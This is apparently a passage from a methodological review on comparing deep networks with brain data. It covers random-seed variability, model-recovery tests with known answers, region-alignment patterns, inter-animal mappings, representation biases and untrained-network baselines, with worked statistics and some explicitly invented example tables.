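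In *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (2024), Rajesh, Jacob and Arun tested two convolutional networks and a transformer, each trained on images of objects, scenes or faces, for known properties of human vision. They did not compare the networks with brain recordings. Training on scenes or faces made the transformer follow Weber's law, by which the smallest noticeable change is proportional to the starting value. The convolutional networks could process partly hidden objects when trained on objects, but not when trained on scenes or faces. The effect of the training images on a given property may therefore depend on the architecture. However, classifying each property as present or absent can exaggerate this dependence, because the same amount of change may move one network past the threshold but not another.

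Even when a study includes many combinations, its analysis can leave out interactions. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted the formula

1 − S = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training samples, and the other letters are constants. The formula adds the effects of N and D, so it implies that a larger network always scores higher and needs fewer samples to reach a given score. But Gokce and Schrimpf also report that larger networks of the same family needed many more samples to reach the same score. That is an interaction, and the formula can't represent it.

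Raugel and colleagues conclude that size, training length and image type affect brain scores "independently and interactively". Their data support this for training length, which they could combine with the other two factors without extra training runs by saving copies of each network during training. But they varied size only with human-centred photographs and image type only with Large networks, so they can't tell whether the advantage of human-centred photographs depends on size.

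Training the Small, Base and Giant networks on each of the three sets of 10 million images would take nine more runs. If training compute is proportional to the number of parameters, these runs would use about four times as much as the three Large networks did, and the Giant networks would account for 91 per cent of that. A minimal test would add only two Small networks, one trained on human-centred photographs and one on satellite images, to complete a two-by-two design with the existing Large networks. Training them would take less than 5 per cent of the compute used for the three Large networks. Using three seeds for each combination would bring the total to 12 networks, ten of them new, and the four extra Large ones would use most of the added compute.

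## Random seeds and tests with a known answer: how far the measurements can be trusted

Many of the studies above trained only one network for each objective, so a gap between two scores could come from the objective or from the random seed. The more networks differ when only the seed changes, the more serious this problem is. Even with many seeds, the measure may give the wrong network a higher score. Researchers can check for this by replacing the brain with a network whose identity they know.

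### Ten networks that differ only in their starting weights

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, changing only the random starting weights. Even the order of the training images stayed the same. Each network classified between 84.4 and 85.9 per cent of test images correctly.

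The researchers then passed 1,000 pictures through every network and made an RSA table for each layer. For each pair of networks, they squared the correlation between the two tables to get the share of variance the tables have in common. The tables were very similar in the first layer, but the shared variance fell to 44 per cent by the last layer. In a second, seven-layer design, it fell to 71 per cent. In AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, the lowest value was 62 per cent, and the value in the layer just before the output was 84 per cent.

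A drop to 44 per cent is large compared with the effects researchers usually study. Training on entirely different photographs of the same categories lowered the shared variance by about as much as changing the starting weights did. Someone who trained one network on each set of photographs could easily mistake an effect of the starting weights for an effect of the photographs.

The networks differed mostly in how they arranged pictures within a category. When Mehrer and colleagues compared only the average activity for each category, the last layers shared 88 per cent of the variance. A classification loss hardly constrains the arrangement within a category, but a contrastive loss does, so it might produce less variation between seeds. If so, the seed variation measured under one objective can't be used to estimate the variation under the other, and a study needs several seeds for both.

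The shared variance also depends on how the networks are trained. Dropout, which switched off 60 per cent of the units at random during training, raised it in the last layer from 44 to about 65 per cent.

These figures measure how closely networks agree with each other, not how much their brain scores vary. Two networks can arrange the same pictures differently and still predict a brain region equally well. Some layers also vary less than others. Cadena and colleagues found that, of AlexNet's layers, the third predicted macaque V4 best, and at that layer networks from different seeds share more than 95 per cent of the variance. This makes it less likely that the large gaps they found between tasks come from the choice of seed.

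### Language models from many seeds

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) found a much larger seed effect in BERT's gender bias. For *The MultiBERTs*, they trained 25 copies of BERT with different starting weights and data orders, then tested each copy on sentences in which a pronoun refers to someone in one of 60 occupations. Each copy's bias score was the correlation, across occupations, between its gender preference and the proportions of men and women in those jobs in the US.

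Accuracy on these sentences was fairly stable, at 62.6 per cent with a spread of 1.2 points, but the bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. If two laboratories had each trained one BERT with this recipe, one could have reported almost no gender bias and the other a strong bias. Part of the variation came from the small classifier that the researchers trained on top of each model, but a good deal came from BERT's own seed.

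Sellam and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by training each of the 25 models for 50,000 more steps on text in which they had swapped "he" and "she" at random. The average bias fell from 0.423 to 0.261. They compared each model with its own earlier version, and the reduction was clear (p = 0.001).

They also trained 25 new models on the swapped text from scratch. These averaged 0.192, against 0.256 for the models with extra training, but this time there were no natural pairs to compare. When the researchers resampled both the seeds and the occupations, the difference had a p-value of 0.132. Resampling only the seeds gave p = 0.005, and resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053. Ignoring one source of chance can therefore make an uncertain result look firm. In a brain comparison, the corresponding sources are the networks, the pictures and the participants.

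For next-word prediction, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, assembled ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured how often two runs gave the same answer to multiple-choice questions, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

At the end of training, κ was about 0.5. On four-option questions with 25 per cent chance agreement, this means two runs choose the same option about 62.5 per cent of the time. Average accuracy was much more stable than the individual answers.

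The exceptions were two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters. In both, the training loss suddenly jumped, and the finished models did clearly worse than the other eight. If one run in five fails like this, a study that compares two objectives with one run each has a 36 per cent chance (1 − 0.8²) of including at least one failure. A jump in the loss is a useful warning, but a researcher with a single run can't tell how much it harmed the model.

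The models' internal activity looked more stable across seeds than that of the image classifiers. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a network's activity. Across seven such properties, the probes gave similar results for every seed. This doesn't contradict the finding of 44 per cent, because two networks can contain the same information in quite different arrangements. A probe needs only one usable direction in the activity, whereas RSA compares the distances between all the inputs.

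### Why one network per objective is not enough

Suppose a researcher trains one network with captions and one without, and subtracts their brain scores. The result is

observed gap = Δ + e₁ − e₀,

where Δ is the effect of the objective and e₁ and e₀ are the deviations due to each network's seed. One gap can't be divided into these parts, since a gap of 0.02 could be all objective, all seed, or an objective effect of 0.05 hidden by bad luck. Only repeated runs show how large the deviations usually are.

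Here are invented scores for five seeds of each kind:

| Objective | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With captions | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Images only | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

If we compared only one network from each row, the gap could range from −0.02 to 0.06. Of the 25 possible pairs, 19 favour captions, three favour images alone and three are tied.

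The average gap across all ten scores is 0.02. The standard deviation within each row is 0.0158, so the standard error of the gap is 0.0158 × √(2/5) = 0.010, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.003 to 0.043. Even with five seeds per objective, the interval just includes zero. Ten seeds per objective, with the same average gap and spread, would narrow it to about 0.005 to 0.035.

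Showing the networks more pictures or recording from more neurons would make each of the ten scores more precise, but the scores would still differ from seed to seed.

Giving both networks the same starting weights sometimes helps. If scores from the same seed have a correlation r across the two objectives, the standard error becomes

σ √(2(1 − r)/n),

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and n is the number of seeds per objective. In the table r happens to be zero, so pairing gains nothing. If r were 0.5, five pairs would be as informative as ten unpaired seeds on each side. The BERT models with extra training made good pairs because each pair shared a finished network. Two networks that share only their random starting weights may have little in common once training on different objectives is over. In this respect, studies that fine-tune one base model have an advantage over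 those that train from scratch.

### Replacing the brain with a known network

Even if one network reliably predicts the brain best across many seeds, it may not be the network most like the brain. A model recovery test examines this by using one of the candidate networks to generate the "brain" data. If the analysis is sound, that network should get the highest score.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, ran a test with a known answer on six architectures, including convolutional networks, a transformer and CORnet-S, which has feedback connections. They treated 3,000 units from one layer of a target network as if they were neurons and tried to predict their responses from a candidate network of each architecture. The candidate with the same architecture as the target usually had a different random seed. The responses had no measurement noise, so the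 task was easier than any real experiment.

With ridge regression, the right architecture scored highest for most layers. But CORnet-S, which has feedback, was a better predictor of some layers of ResNet18, which has none. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain region might have concluded that the region uses feedback. With linear CKA, the right architecture scored highest for every target, though sometimes by a small margin.

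Photographs and computer-generated objects distinguished the architectures better than textures and noise did, even in early layers. This matters because the standard tests for V1 and V2 had used textures and noise.

In a further test, Han and colleagues left the target's own architecture out of the candidates and tried only to identify whether the target used convolution or attention. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three target networks. The two groups did not differ significantly for 15 target layers under CKA, or for ten under regression. This test is closer to comparing models with a brain, since no candidate model has the brain's architecture.

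AlexNet predicted recordings from macaque visual cortex about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet, as measured by regression scores. The two targets are different enough that the comparison is rough, but it suggests that current scores are already near the level a correct model would reach. If so, a better model could not score much higher.

### Twenty networks and 4.5 million judgements

Real data are noisy, and Avitan and Golan built that noise into their test. They used the judgements in which people pick the odd one out of three pictures, and 20 vision networks with varied architectures and training. Each network had a matrix of weights W that could mix and rescale its units. The similarity S of two pictures was the dot product of their transformed activity, and the probability that picture a is the odd one out of a, b and c was

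p(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)].

Picture a is therefore the likely choice when b and c are similar. The constant T sets how random the answers are.

The test had four steps:

1. Fit W for each network to 4.5 million human judgements.
2. Adjust T until the network's simulated answers were as variable as people's. When 30 people judged the same pictures, the majority view of the others matched a person's answer 67.8 per cent of the time.
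3. Choose one network and simulate a new set of answers from it.
4. Fit all 20 networks to the simulated answers from scratch, and see which best predicts answers about new pictures.

Avitan and Golan did this 30 times for each network, or 600 times for every size of dataset. Guessing would identify the right network 5 per cent of the time:

| Simulated judgements used for fitting | Right network identified |
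|---|---|
| Thousands | less than 20% |
| 100,000 | less than 50% |
| 4.2 million | less than 80% |

For four of the 20 networks, more than one rival on average predicted each network's answers better than the network itself did. OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 often scored highest on answers that another network had generated. So if CLIP comes first on real human judgements, that is only weak evidence that people's representations resemble CLIP's, and even weaker evidence that training on captions explains the resemblance.

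Another result is more relevant to questions about objectives. Avitan and Golan added ten networks, most of them image-text models, and sorted all 30 into supervised, unsupervised and image-text groups. They then checked only whether the highest-scoring network came from the right group. With 4.2 million judgements it did so 73.7 per cent of the time, so the analysis would have indicated the wrong kind of objective in more than a quarter of cases.

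Reducing every network to 500 dimensions did not improve recovery, so the larger W of networks with more units does not seem to explain the errors. The networks whose geometry had to change most to match people's judgements were the hardest to recover, which suggests that the fitting itself causes much of the problem. After such a change, a network's answers reflect the human data more than they reflect its original representation, and another network that was closer to people's judgements from the start may learn those answers more easily.

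Avitan and Golan tried a full matrix, a narrower one, a single weight for each unit, and no fitting. As the fitting became more flexible, the networks predicted people better but became harder to tell apart, which made recovery less accurate. With the full matrix, several networks came close to the limit set by human variability, and none was significantly ahead of all the others. A researcher who chose the method by predictive accuracy alone would choose the one that is worst at identifying the right network.

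The percentages apply only to this task and these networks. Brain recordings are continuous and have many channels, so recovery could be better or worse with them. The closed set also makes the test easier, because the right answer is always among the candidates.

Matched experiments could include this kind of test with little extra work. With several seeds per objective, a researcher can use one network as a stand-in for the brain, add realistic noise, and compute the gap between the remaining networks' scores, caption-trained minus image-only. The gap should be positive when the stand-in was trained on captions and negative when it was trained on images alone. If the two gaps were instead +0.05 and +0.01, the score would favour caption-trained networks even when the stand-in had never learned from captions, and a gap of +0.02 in a real brain would not show which kind of network the brain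 resembles more.

### Relations between brain regions

A different kind of score may separate networks that tie on the usual ones. *Only Brains Align with Brains*, which compared 47 models with scans of people watching short videos, found so many ties partly because linear predictivity had reached its limit. In nearly all regions, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did. RSA did not show the same limit.

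The study's stricter test correlates a network layer's alignment pattern, its list of scores for 19 visual regions, with the alignment pattern of a brain region.

In an invented example, V1 in one brain scores 1.0 for V1, 0.6 for V4 and 0.4 for a motion area in another brain. For the same regions, Model A scores 0.90, 0.55 and 0.35, and Model B scores 0.90, 0.95 and 0.85. The models tie on V1, but A's scores correlate with the brain's at nearly 1 and B's at 0.33. Model B predicts V1 well but is a poor model of it, because it contains much that V1 does not.

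On the real data, no model's pattern matched a region as well as another person's brain did. The V-JEPA 2 models, which had the highest ordinary scores, matched the patterns of most regions poorly. Only a few models were level with the best on both tests, and in most regions V-JEPA 2 was not among them. The brain patterns also have some independent support, because in six regions they resembled the density of nerve fibres between regions, measured in 1,065 other people, more than chance would predict.

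The correlation ignores the size of the differences between regions. If Model B had scored 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85, its correlation with the V1 pattern would be 0.76, even though the model would predict all three regions almost equally well. Because the 47 models differ in many ways at once, their patterns can't show which feature of training made one better than another, but applying the test to matched networks would.

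### A mapping that works between brains

Tests like these have led some researchers to think that a comparison can be good at predicting the brain or good at telling models apart, but not both. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*. They propose using the least flexible kind of mapping that can predict one animal's brain from another's. A model that resembles the brain should then map to an animal's brain as another animal of the same species would.

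To compare mappings, they ask whether the same brain area in two animals looks more alike than two different areas. Let a be the average dissimilarity between recordings of the same area in different animals, and b the average dissimilarity between different areas. The specificity is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A stricter mapping is not always more specific, as some invented numbers show. A very strict mapping might give a = 0.7 and b = 0.9, because it fails to match even the same area across animals, so s is only 0.22. A very flexible one might give a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, so s = 0.50. A mapping in between might give a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, so s = 0.67.

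Thobani and colleagues first looked for the right mapping in a simulated population of AlexNets that differed only in their seeds. Each unit in these networks adds up its inputs and then passes the sum through an activation function that keeps the output positive. One network's activity was close to a linear transformation of another's before this function, but linear regression worked noticeably less well after it.

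A single unit shows why. Suppose its summed input for three pictures is −3, 0 and 3 in one network, and 3, 0 and −3 in another. Multiplying by −1 turns one list into the other. The networks used the function log(1 + eˣ), which gives outputs of 0.05, 0.69 and 3.05 in the first network and the reverse in the second. No straight line relates these two sets of outputs. The solution is to undo the function, fit the linear map, and apply the function again. In the simulated population, this mapping beat linear regression on both prediction and specificity. A strict method that pairs individual units did worse on both. Some of the apparent difference between seeds may therefore come from how researchers compare the networks.

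An approximate version of the mapping also gave the best predictions in recordings from 31 mice. In human brain scans, ordinary ridge regression did at least as well, perhaps because scans are too coarse to show the effect of the activation function.

The idea also requires predicting in both directions. If a network has many units with no counterpart in the brain, a regression from network to brain can give them zero weight without lowering the score. But brain activity can't predict those units, so they lower the score in the reverse direction. Thobani and colleagues compared networks trained to place similar units near each other with networks trained without this constraint. The networks predicted the brain about equally well, but brain activity best predicted the networks with a moderate constraint. However, the reverse score may depend on which neurons the researchers happened to record,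 a problem Thobani's group plans to study.

This is good evidence that prediction and specificity don't always conflict, but it doesn't remove Avitan and Golan's concern. Specificity here mostly means telling apart brain areas, or layers of one kind of network. V1 and high-level visual cortex probably differ far more than two networks trained on the same images with different objectives. The reverse prediction also can't be made from odd-one-out judgements, because a choice among three pictures can't predict thousands of units. Running the recovery test with two-way regression on simulated recordings would show whether the method can also identify a training objective.

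### Large signals and important ones

All these scores depend on how strongly a network represents each feature. In *Representation Biases* (2026), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues argue that the strongest signals are not necessarily the most important ones. They draw mainly on the experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024).

In the simplest experiment, a small network receives 32 inputs that are each 0 or 1, and is trained on two tasks at once. The easy task is to report the value of one input, and the hard task is to report whether an odd number of four other inputs are 1. The network learns both tasks perfectly, and both end in the same kind of yes-or-no decision. Yet in the layer before the output, the easy feature explains over 50 per cent of the variance in activity and the hard one about 5 per cent.

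One cause of the gap is that the network learns the easy feature first. Training the hard task first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another cause is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways that are not linear transformations of each other. The feature's signal is then spread over more dimensions, and two networks that solve the same hard task may look different.

Under representational similarity analysis (RSA), a network trained on both an easy and a hard task looks very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. In another experiment, networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. Agreement between individuals is therefore an unsafe upper limit for a model, because a model could predict a brain as well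 as other brains do and still lack something that all those brains compute.

The effect on a matched difference is easy to calculate for linear CKA. Let three networks each represent two uncorrelated features:

| Network | Strong or equal feature | Other feature |
|---|---|---|
| P | easy, variance 10 | hard feature 1, variance 1 |
| Q | easy, variance 10 | hard feature 2, variance 1 |
| R | easy, variance 1 | hard feature 1, variance 1 |

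P and Q compute different hard features, but their CKA is 100/101, or 0.99. P and R compute the same two features, but their CKA is 11/√202, or 0.77. If the training objectives differed within each pair, a researcher might conclude from the first CKA that the objective hardly matters, although it changed one of the two features. The researcher might also conclude from the second that the objective changed the computation, when it only changed the strength of one signal.

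In both cases the error lies in interpreting the result, not in the matched design. The objective caused the gap in CKA, because nothing else varied, but a change in measured activity doesn't imply a change of the same size in what the network does. The same caution applies to ties. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that very different vision models may have near-equal brain scores because of simple features that any objective will teach.

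Linear predictivity has a different form of the problem. Strong signals in the brain data dominate the explained variance, so a network can score well without predicting the weak ones. Weighting all dimensions equally would not be a good remedy, because many of the weak dimensions are noise.

A better check is to test the networks on tasks that require the feature, then alter their activity and see whether their behaviour changes. These interventions also have limits, because researchers tend to choose which activity to alter using the same methods that favour strong signals. It is also unclear how well the numbers from these small networks apply to other systems. Similar biases appear in convolutional networks and transformers, but nobody has a full list of the features that a large network or a brain computes.

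### Untrained networks as a baseline

Part of a score reflects the network's architecture rather than learning. Even with random weights, a network transforms its inputs in a way that depends on its architecture, and this can be enough for a respectable score. In Konkle and Alvarez's study, untrained networks were competitive with trained ones in early visual cortex.

In *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*, Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026) studied networks that classify the tracks of charged particles in a nuclear physics detector. They trained a new classifier on the output of each network, once when the network had random weights and once after it had been trained, keeping the network's weights fixed both times. One of the two designs had only about 84,000 weights, yet its output was already highly informative on several tasks before training.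 A researcher who tested only the trained version would have attributed that information to training.

Van der Wal and colleagues used the same kind of baseline for their language probes. They divided the number of bits needed to describe the labels using a trained network's activity by the number needed using an untrained network's. A ratio near 0 means training made the information much easier to extract, and a ratio of 1 means it made no difference.

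In a matched pair, subtracting the untrained score leaves Δ unchanged, because both networks have the same architecture and therefore the same baseline. But the baseline is still useful for judging how large Δ is relative to the gain from training. Suppose two objectives give scores of 0.40 and 0.38. If untrained networks score 0.30, training added 0.10 and 0.08, a modest difference. If untrained networks score 0.37, training added 0.03 and 0.01, so the first objective added three times as much as the second.

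Accounting for the untrained network's score, the baseline, can reverse a conclusion about which architecture learned more. A network that goes from 0.35 to 0.40 with training has a higher final score than one that goes from 0.25 to 0.38, but it gained only 0.05 from training, while the other gained 0.13. Untrained networks' scores also vary with the seed, so the baseline should be an average over several untrained networks.

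Agreement between networks has to be compared with a baseline, because it doesn't always increase with learning. Mehrer and colleagues found that the last layers of their ten networks were highly consistent after one pass through the images and became less consistent as accuracy improved. In the language models, agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to 0.5. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early models agreed because they all gave the same wrong default answers.
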